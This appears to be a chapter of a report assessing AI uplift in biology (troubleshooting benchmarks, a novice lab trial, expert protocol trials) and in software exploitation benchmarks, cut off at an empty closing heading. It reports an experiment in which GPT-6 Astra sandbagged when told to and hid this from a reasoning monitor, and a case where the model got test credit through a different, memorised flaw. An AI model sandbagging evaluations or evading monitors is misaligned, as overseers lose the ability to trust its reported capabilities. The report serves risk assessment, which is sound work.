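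AI developers test models' troubleshooting ability because a novice who has a dangerous protocol may fail for lack of that skill. OpenAI explains this reasoning in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August versions of its Sol and Luna models. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

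### Four tests of troubleshooting

OpenAI uses four tests of these skills and sets a threshold for each from the scores of human experts.

The virology test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 350 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. An expert who did better than 78% of the group scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds that score to 31% and uses it as a threshold, which both August models exceeded.

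Experts who scored 22.1% could still have judged most of the statements correctly. Suppose every question had seven statements and an expert judged each one correctly 80% of the time, independently. They would get 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the questions completely right. At 92% per statement, they would get 56%. A moderate advantage on single statements therefore becomes a much larger one in the final score.

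ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI made 108 of its questions open-ended, which is harder because the model has to propose a fix instead of choosing one. Each question contains a common published protocol with a glaring error added, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience also took the test, and their 80th-percentile score, 54%, is the threshold. Sol, the better of the two August models, scored 44.14%.

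OpenAI made the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has not published it. The test has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions about points where a lack of hands-on experience would hold someone back. Some of the answers are known only to people in the field, and others only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. The threshold is 80%, the score the experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer. A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's, so this is probably a higher bar than one expert's score would be. Luna did best with 82.97%, which is less than two questions above the threshold. That score counts the questions Luna refused as correct.

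For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each introducing a subtle or realistic mistake and describing the failed outcome. The test has 156 questions, and its 52 protocols are not available online. Both August models scored above the threshold of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among twelve other experts who took the test.

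Each August model therefore passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated both High. But only ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench closely resemble Ben's situation, because they give the model a written protocol and a failed result, which it has to explain or fix. The other two tests always include the right answer in a list of options, which Ben doesn't have.

### Newer models and the problem of refusals

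OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives September results for GPT-6 Astra and later results for its sister model, GPT-6 Sol. The virology test had 322 questions by then.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6, best August score | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 31% | Above threshold | 50.6% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 44.1% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
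| Tacit-knowledge test | 80% | 83.0%, refusals counted as correct | 79.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Above threshold | 45.3% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's virology score is about what someone would get in the seven-statement example by judging 92% of statements correctly.

The last two columns differ because developers train models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal gets no credit even if the model knows the answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 of the 60 questions, so it got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. The lower score understates what Astra knows, and the higher one probably overstates it. Leaving out the 16 questions gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is a fair estimate only if those questions were no harder than the rest.

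The lower score better reflects the help an ordinary user would get, while someone who got around the refusals might get help closer to the higher score. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some adjusted and unadjusted results mostly to safety training, not to a change in what the models can do. Astra does not exceed the ProtocolQA threshold however refusals are scored.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model, which OpenAI released in November, a score of about 61% on the virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. GPT-6.2 Astra also got about 61% on a newer version of the test that SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts, so clever guessing probably doesn't explain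 its score.

These gains don't extend to all of biology. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model's results on OpenAI's own tests for the High rating fell slightly, though OpenAI kept the rating.

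Mowshowitz also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra to do this lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong.

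That experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging, but it is not evidence that Astra sandbagged on the troubleshooting tests. Sandbagging is also an unlikely explanation for the low ProtocolQA scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same and was much worse at hiding sandbagging, with the monitor catching nearly all of its spoiled answers.

### Why published protocols seem harder

Models pass the test with unpublished protocols but fail the one with published protocols. This seems odd, because many of the published protocols were probably in the models' training data, which should make an added error easier to spot.

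Most of the difference between the models' results on the two tests comes from the thresholds, which are based on experts' scores. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same on both tests, 44.4% on ProtocolQA and 45.3% on TroubleshootingBench, but the thresholds were 54% and 36.4%. It therefore failed the first by 9.6 points and passed the second by 8.9. The thresholds account for 17.6 points of that 18.5-point swing, and the model's own scores account for 0.9. GPT-6 Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench's unpublished protocols, and its own scores account for about 7 points of a 25-point swing.

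The experts probably did better on ProtocolQA because its errors are obvious and its protocols are common enough that many of them will have used a similar procedure. In TroubleshootingBench, the errors are subtle, and each protocol is one scientist's own version of a procedure in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. An expert in one of these fields may have little experience of the others, whereas a model has been trained on text about all of them.

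ProtocolQA's errors are in the written procedure, while TroubleshootingBench includes mistakes someone made when carrying out the procedure. A model could find some written errors by comparing the text with the standard version, but that comparison won't reveal mistakes made in the lab.

Another possible explanation is that some ProtocolQA questions have several good answers. The original multiple-choice options ruled out the alternatives, and without those options a grader might mark a sensible fix as wrong. That would lower the experts' scores too, so it can't by itself explain why they outscored the models.

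Both thresholds depend on few people. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores. If the 12 are a random sample of such scientists, a 91% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the sixth-highest score to the highest. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI tested, passed TroubleshootingBench by only 2.2 points, and a slightly different group of experts might have reversed that result. Astra passed by 12 points, so a different group would be less likely to reverse its result.

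The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 44.1% to Astra's 41.4% is weak evidence that Astra is worse at fixing published protocols, because a score near 44% on 108 questions has a standard error of up to about five points.

The models' scores should matter more to Ben than the thresholds. The models get a little under half of the questions right on both familiar and unfamiliar protocols, so they are not relying only on memorised text. This matters to someone whose protocol differs from anything in print.

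OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test because models may be close to the point where higher scores stop being informative. This is surprising for TroubleshootingBench, since Astra still gets half its questions wrong. Disputed answers to many of the questions it misses could explain OpenAI's view, and the experts' low scores are consistent with that. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench at the end of October, when its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) included it alongside ProtocolQA.

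### From a right answer to a working experiment

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench supply a full protocol and a description of what went wrong, but a novice may have neither. Their protocol may be missing steps, so the model would have to complete it as well as correct it. They also may not know which details of a failed result matter, and a vague description is likely to get less useful advice.

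BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov introduced in 2024, tests whether models can find the error in a protocol without a description of the failure. Each protocol contains one error that would make it fail, along with several harmless changes. Models in 2024 did worse than human experts, but that result is now old. LABBench2 (2026), the successor to the collection that includes ProtocolQA, tests similar research skills in more realistic settings and is harder for models than the original.

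Real laboratory results can also be hard to read. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that daily lab work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which existing tests may miss. It introduces BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Such data is closer to the evidence a novice would have, but somebody still had to run the experiments well enough to produce it.

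A faulty protocol may also contain more than one error. Suppose Ben's has three, and a model has a 48% chance of fixing each, independently and in a single attempt. It then has an 11% chance (0.48³) of fixing all three, while an expert with a 36.4% chance of fixing each has a 5% chance. The model is unlikely to fix all three, but it is about 2.3 times as likely to do so as the expert, compared with about 1.3 times for a single error.

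Ben can try again if the first fix fails, but the published scores don't show how much this would help, because they give only the average share of single attempts that succeed. A model that scores 48% might have about an even chance on every question, so Ben would need about two attempts on average. Or it might always get the same 48% of questions right and the rest wrong, so asking again would never help. Each new attempt could also use up materials and take weeks, whereas Ben could check his list of number plates against a registry in minutes.

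None of the four tests includes a person who has to act on the answer. Ben must decide whether to believe the model, understand the change it suggests, and then make that change properly. If the suggestion is wrong, he may break a part of the protocol that worked. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer evaluation that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using benign organisms. This covers more of the job than correction does, but a simulation can't show whether a novice could physically do what the model planned.

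The tests also lack a baseline, such as novices who have the faulty protocol and a search engine but no model. Suppose a novice would find the fault 10% of the time with a search engine and 45% of the time with a model, an uplift of 35 percentage points. A trained biologist who would find it 40% of the time without the model gains only 5 points from using it, yet the model's test score could be 45% in both cases.

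If Ben carries out a correct fix properly only half the time, his chance of a working experiment rises from 5% to only 22.5%, so his uplift falls to 17.5 points. If he lacked the equipment, his uplift would be zero, however good the advice was.

Comparing a model with experts still helps show whether it could replace a knowledgeable adviser. Someone who already has an equally skilled adviser would gain little from the model, but a novice without one could gain a lot, since few people can ask a virologist to look over a dangerous protocol without raising suspicion.

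OpenAI calls its High rating for Astra precautionary and says further studies of people working in laboratories could change it. Such studies, including the trial of novices in a real laboratory, can measure whether advice leads to a working experiment.

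## What happens when novices start without a protocol?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete a series of biology tasks. The research group Active Site gave them goals but no protocols, and let about half of them use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with complex work in a real laboratory. Most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. Like Ana, the novices started with only a goal. They also had to do the work by hand, which the troubleshooting tests leave out.

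### How the trial worked

The tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but the researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease and kept the tasks separate. After a pipetting exercise, participants could work on growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which made up the core sequence.

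Each task came with a standard for success but no method, so participants had to find one themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Apart from safety training, nobody taught them to use the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could retry a task as often as they liked. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

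All participants took a four-hour course in using AI models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers. The 77 people in the model group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally block some biology questions, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

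| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

### Only nine people finished

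Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core sequence, as did four of the 77 in the model group. If the models had made no difference, at least four of those nine people would have come from the model group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), so the result is no evidence that the models helped.

It is also poor evidence that they didn't. With nine finishers, the difference could have been statistically significant (P < 0.05) only if at least eight had been in the model group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

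Hong and colleagues had assumed that many more participants would finish: 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group. Those rates would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the power to detect a doubling of the odds was only 36%, so the trial would have missed an increase to about 12% nearly two times in three.

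Growing cells is a better test because more than half of the participants without a model managed it. The model group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. As in the five-step example with unlimited retries, part of the benefit was saved time.

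Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways other than access to models. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and with enough tests, one will probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

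### Pooled results and partial progress

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one Bayesian analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the analysis's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

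The same analysis puts the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the analysis also uses results from the other tasks, where model users mostly did better. This makes sense if models help with all the tasks in roughly the same way, but the poor result for DNA assembly is a reason to doubt that. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

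Even if the estimated multiplier of 1.32 is right, it would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to only 8.7%. The top of its interval, 2.35, would raise the rate to 15.5%, so most novices would still fail.

The clearest sign that models helped was partial progress. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at every step except the final step of DNA assembly. These results overlap, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A further analysis avoided this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached in a task. The estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

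More progress didn't always lead to more success, and the results of the DNA task suggest why. Model users asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A novice may not be able to tell bad advice from good, so starting faster can just mean making a mistake sooner.

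Heavy model users were not significantly better at growing cells than light users. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

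The trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But it may understate what novices can now do with AI, because the models it used are more than a year old and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

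### If they had started with a protocol

The trial measured Ana's uplift, though its participants started from scratch only in a relative sense, because both groups could search the open web for protocols. Someone who found one and asked a model why it had failed was in Ben's position for that part of the work. But we can't work out Ben's uplift from the results, because neither group was given a partial or faulty protocol and the results don't separate people who had found a good protocol from people who hadn't.

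A model could add either less or more for someone who already has a protocol than for someone who starts without one. If models mainly help people find and understand a method, they will add less, because a protocol is a substitute for much of that help. If models are better at finding a fault in a method than at supplying the whole method, they will add more for someone whose protocol nearly works. In that case the model and the protocol are complements, as in the five-step example.

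The trial partly supports both views. Models helped people get started, which a protocol would also have done. In the DNA task, however, the models often got the materials wrong. A protocol with the right materials would have left the user with steps where a model might have been more useful.

### Novices working at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that required only a computer. They tested 57 novices across eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no science or engineering background and answered questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

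After adjustment for differences between people and questions, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

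On the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI also uses, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22% for experts. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30, which favored the novices in this comparison. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

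The 3.4-fold rise is above the top of Active Site's interval for a typical task, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Better models don't explain it either, because both studies used models from about the same period. The likeliest reason is that a novice can get full credit on a computer task by copying a model's correct answer without understanding it, whereas a novice in a laboratory who has the correct answer still has to do the lab work. The participants also differed, since some of those in the computer study had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, while the only background all of Active Site's novices shared was a short course.

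The task set most relevant to Ben, a long virology design problem, was the only one where models gave no advantage. Both groups received the published paper describing the underlying method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the problem from finding the literature to interpreting it, which left less for a model to add.

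That result favours the view that a protocol and a model are substitutes, but the evidence is weak. Only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. No group worked without the paper, so something about the task other than the paper may have removed the advantage. The paper was also complete, so participants had no damaged or faulty document to repair. Even if a model adds little for someone with a good account of the method, it may add a lot for someone with a bad one.

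Other evidence from the same study suggests that correction matters. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify what participants wrote about their work, and estimate that access to AI raised the share of responses showing a major error correction by 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67). Only 12% of model users rated finding errors as the most useful kind of help, so people may underestimate how much they gain from error-finding help.

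The study also found that 89.6% of model users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure depends on what people chose to mention in their notes, so it is a poor measure of how often the safeguards worked.

### Experts writing protocols with a model

AI developers also run trials in which people write a protocol but don't carry it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one in which PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Some used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and a control group worked without the model. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring, which counts up to 18 critical failures in each protocol.

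Anthropic repeated the trial with successive models. The April 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on that model.

| Model that participants used | Days allowed | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not given in the summary | 4.3 |

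For the first three models, more time was associated with fewer failures. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the models, and the rise from 5.6 to 6.6 failures doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5. The comparison with the control group, which had no model, is more informative. Groups with Opus 4.6 made significantly fewer critical failures than the control group. In the Mythos Preview trial, mean overall scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best group with a model.

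Anthropic originally planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 report, it lowered that threshold to 1.8 after experts advised it on what goes wrong when people put a complex protocol into practice. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but is well above the new one.

The new figure is easier to defend than the old one, although a developer invites suspicion when it tightens a standard shortly before a model would have met it. If the 18 failures are equally likely and independent, and any one of them would ruin the experiment, then an average of 4.5 failures means only 0.6% of protocols would have none (0.75¹⁸). With an average of 1.8, the share would be 15% (0.9¹⁸). Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would raise both shares. According to the summary, nobody using Mythos Preview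 produced a complete protocol.

The participants had days to check their drafts, so the remaining failures are ones neither the expert nor the model fixed. Such a draft resembles what Ben holds, in that much of it is right but he can't see which parts are wrong. The trial measured how good the drafts were but didn't test how much a model would help someone else who started with one.

### Experts and non-experts judging the help

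Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives no new count of critical failures. Its human tests are mainly red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model so that its developer can judge the risk. Experts rated the uplift from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The median for Mythos Preview was also 2 (*Section 2*). No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

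These ratings are opinions, and they can vary widely. The September report describes the views of three chemistry experts. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Ratings also don't compare two groups of people, so they can't measure uplift the way a trial can.

More than a dozen experts tested Opus 4.6 and found it useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but they also reported overconfidence and invented citations. A separate trial of Opus 4.6 had 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology write plans for new biological methods. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

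For the September report, Anthropic also asked its STEM fellows, as non-experts, to try to design a harmful biological agent. The model did much of the design work, but the plans were only marginally feasible, partly because the protocols had significant gaps. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

A defensive exercise suggests that biologists with general training may do nearly as well as specialists when both use a language model. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three didn't. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists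 noticed a drawback that was missing from the model's output. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and every team had a model, so the exercise doesn't show what they would have achieved without one.

Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. This is a particular problem for someone who obtained a protocol without the training to write it. The failed protocol gives them something specific to ask about, so they may ask the right question, but they may still be unable to recognise a bad answer.

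Someone who already has a half-working protocol can probably judge the advice better. Anthropic judges that another model, Sonnet 5, gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have expertise. The Active Site trial can't resolve that uncertainty, because it admitted only novices.

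## How much does information about a flaw help a model attack software?

The laboratory trials didn't compare people who had a protocol with people who didn't. This kind of comparison is easier with software, because researchers can repeat an attack on copies of the same program and change only what the attacker knows.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. For much software, a tool called a compiler then turns the source code into a compiled program, which a computer can run but people struggle to understand. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids, such as reveal private data. An exploit uses a vulnerability to do this, and a patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability.

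An attacker may have only the program they want to break into, or may also have a description of one of its flaws. An attacker with a description still needs an exploit, and can ask a model to supply the missing code. The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes descriptions of known flaws so that owners can protect their systems, but attackers can use them against owners who haven't installed the patch. These descriptions are therefore probably much easier to obtain than working notes for a dangerous laboratory procedure.

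### The same flaws with and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) built an agent (a model that can act by using tools) from GPT-4 and tested it on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without it. They concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

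A year later, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent receives a general task and the application's address. It succeeds if it causes any one of eight kinds of harm, such as making the site unavailable or reading its database. The "one-day" setting adds the short description of the flaw from the public database. The best success rates from that study, as listed in *CyberEvolver* (2026), appear here beside the earlier result.

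| Test | Without description | With description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | 7% | 87% | 80 points |
| CVE-Bench, one attempt | 8.0% | 7.0% | −1 point |
| CVE-Bench, five attempts | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.5 points |

Given five attempts, the model succeeded on one more of the 40 flaws when it had the description. With a single attempt, it scored one point lower with the description, a difference small enough to be chance.

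A little algebra helps explain how a description can be worth 80 points in one test and almost nothing in another. Let e be the share of flaws an agent can exploit with a description, and f the share of those it could also have exploited without one. If a description never hurts, the success rate without it is e × f, so the description adds:

e − ef = e(1 − f)

In the 2024 test, the agent could exploit 13 of the 15 flaws when told about them (e = 13/15), but it could find only one of those 13 itself (f = 1/13). In CVE-Bench with five attempts, e was only 5/40, so information about the flaws could raise the success rate by at most 12.5 percentage points, even if f were zero. The measured f was 4/5, perhaps because the best agents used standard automated tools that both find and exploit certain flaws.

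Chance doesn't explain why e was so different in the two tests, because even with only 15 flaws, a 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from about 60% to 98%. The two tests used different flaws and counted different tasks as success. *CyberEvolver* reports that later auditors also found problems with the validity of CVE-Bench's original design.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed the company's threshold for High cyber capability on CVE-Bench with no description of the flaw and no source code. A month later OpenAI retired the test because models' scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. A description can add almost nothing to the success rate of a model that exploits nearly every flaw without one.

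This is some of the most direct evidence that the value of a description has fallen, but it has limits. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges, used version 1.0 of the test, and reports that its own security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. The flaws also date from 2024, so newer models may have learned the public descriptions in training and not need to be given them.

### More information at each level

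*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) varies the information more finely. It tests models on 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, the model must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw but is usually a step short of a working exploit. The input must crash the old version of the program but not the patched version, which shows that it triggers the right flaw.

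| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of that, and a record showing where the program crashed |
| 3 | All of that, the patch and the corrected source code |

Level 3 represents an attacker who studies a newly released patch. A patch has to change the faulty part of the program, so anyone who examines it can find that part. Owners who delay installing the patch are then more exposed than they were before its release.

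The main CyberGym scores are for level 1. In 2025 GPT-5 scored 22.0% when it could reason at length and 7.7% when it couldn't. By June 2026 the general model GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and a version specialised for security scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In about a year, models became roughly four times as successful at using a description of a flaw.

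An increase in e makes a description more valuable unless f rises too. In 2025 there were already signs that models could find flaws on their own. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 projects without describing any flaw, the agents found 25 previously unknown flaws. That is about six per 100 projects, so Ben's description would still have been a large advantage against any one project.

A comparison of levels 0 and 1 could exaggerate that advantage, because the agent succeeds only if it triggers one particular flaw. Most attackers don't care which flaw they use. In the CyberGym tests, agents trying to reproduce known flaws sometimes triggered different ones by accident, including ten that were previously unknown. The descriptions were also better than some an attacker would find, since Wang and colleagues discarded flaws whose records didn't give enough information about their location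 and cause.

A description of a flaw also helps people without AI a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Automated tools that feed a program random inputs took a median of 324 days to reveal the flaws in the projects CyberGym draws from. These figures measure different kinds of effort, but they suggest Ben's baseline is far higher than Ana's.

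### What the tests of late 2026 give the model

OpenAI now uses four public tests that start from different material. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from known flaws. In SEC-Bench Pro, the model gets limited information and must find and trigger flaws in JavaScript engines, the software that runs code on web pages. In SRE-Bench, the model must work out what a compiled program does without the source code.

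The safety report for GPT-6 Astra describes the tests but gives many of the scores only in charts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's figures.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Source code, description and patch | Take control of the program, with credit for partial progress | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, new flaws | Recently disclosed flaws | Take control of the program | 11.5% | 39.0% |
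| ExploitGym | Source code, description and an input that triggers the flaw | Take control of the program | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Limited information | Find and trigger the flaw | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | A compiled program | Meet six objectives about how it works | 55.9% | 88.0% |

Astra scores twice as high on SEC-Bench Pro as on ExploitGym, even though it gets more help on ExploitGym. This is most likely because the tasks end at different points. A model passes SEC-Bench Pro by producing roughly what it is given at the start of ExploitGym, an input that triggers the flaw. On ExploitGym, it must then build the rest of the exploit. If models can already find and trigger most flaws, someone who gives them a triggering input spares them the easier part of the work. The targets also differ, so the scores aren't an exact measure of how much harder the rest of the exploit is.

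A larger result from OpenAI also suggests that exploiting a flaw is harder than triggering it. GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and produced working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It failed to exploit the other 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for only 166. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%.

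Astra gets full marks on ExploitBench, which seems to contradict this pattern. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym, partly because it gives the model less information about the flaw and partly because it leaves more of the target's defences on. But ExploitBench uses only 41 flaws and combines the results of five attempts at each, and OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training.

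In one case, Astra couldn't turn a flaw's description and patch into a working exploit, and instead used a different flaw it had learned about in training. It received credit on the test for this, even though it hadn't completed the material it was given.

The version with new flaws avoids this problem because those flaws were disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Its score of 39.0% is much lower, but memory may not explain the whole drop. If 39% is the success rate for single attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. Attempts at the same flaw probably aren't independent, so extra attempts would help less than this calculation suggests.

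Attackers most often hold a compiled program, because anyone who installs an application has one, whereas many companies keep their source code secret. Making a compiled program understandable mostly means converting it into a readable form, though the model has to guess the names and comments that the compiler usually discards. On SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, Astra fully solved 88.0% of the 262 challenges on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The challenges come from 19 private programs, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. Keeping source code secret probably protects companies less than it used to.

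These scores come from tests without the safeguards that ordinary users face. The public version of Astra blocked exploit creation at launch, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

### Does the description still matter?

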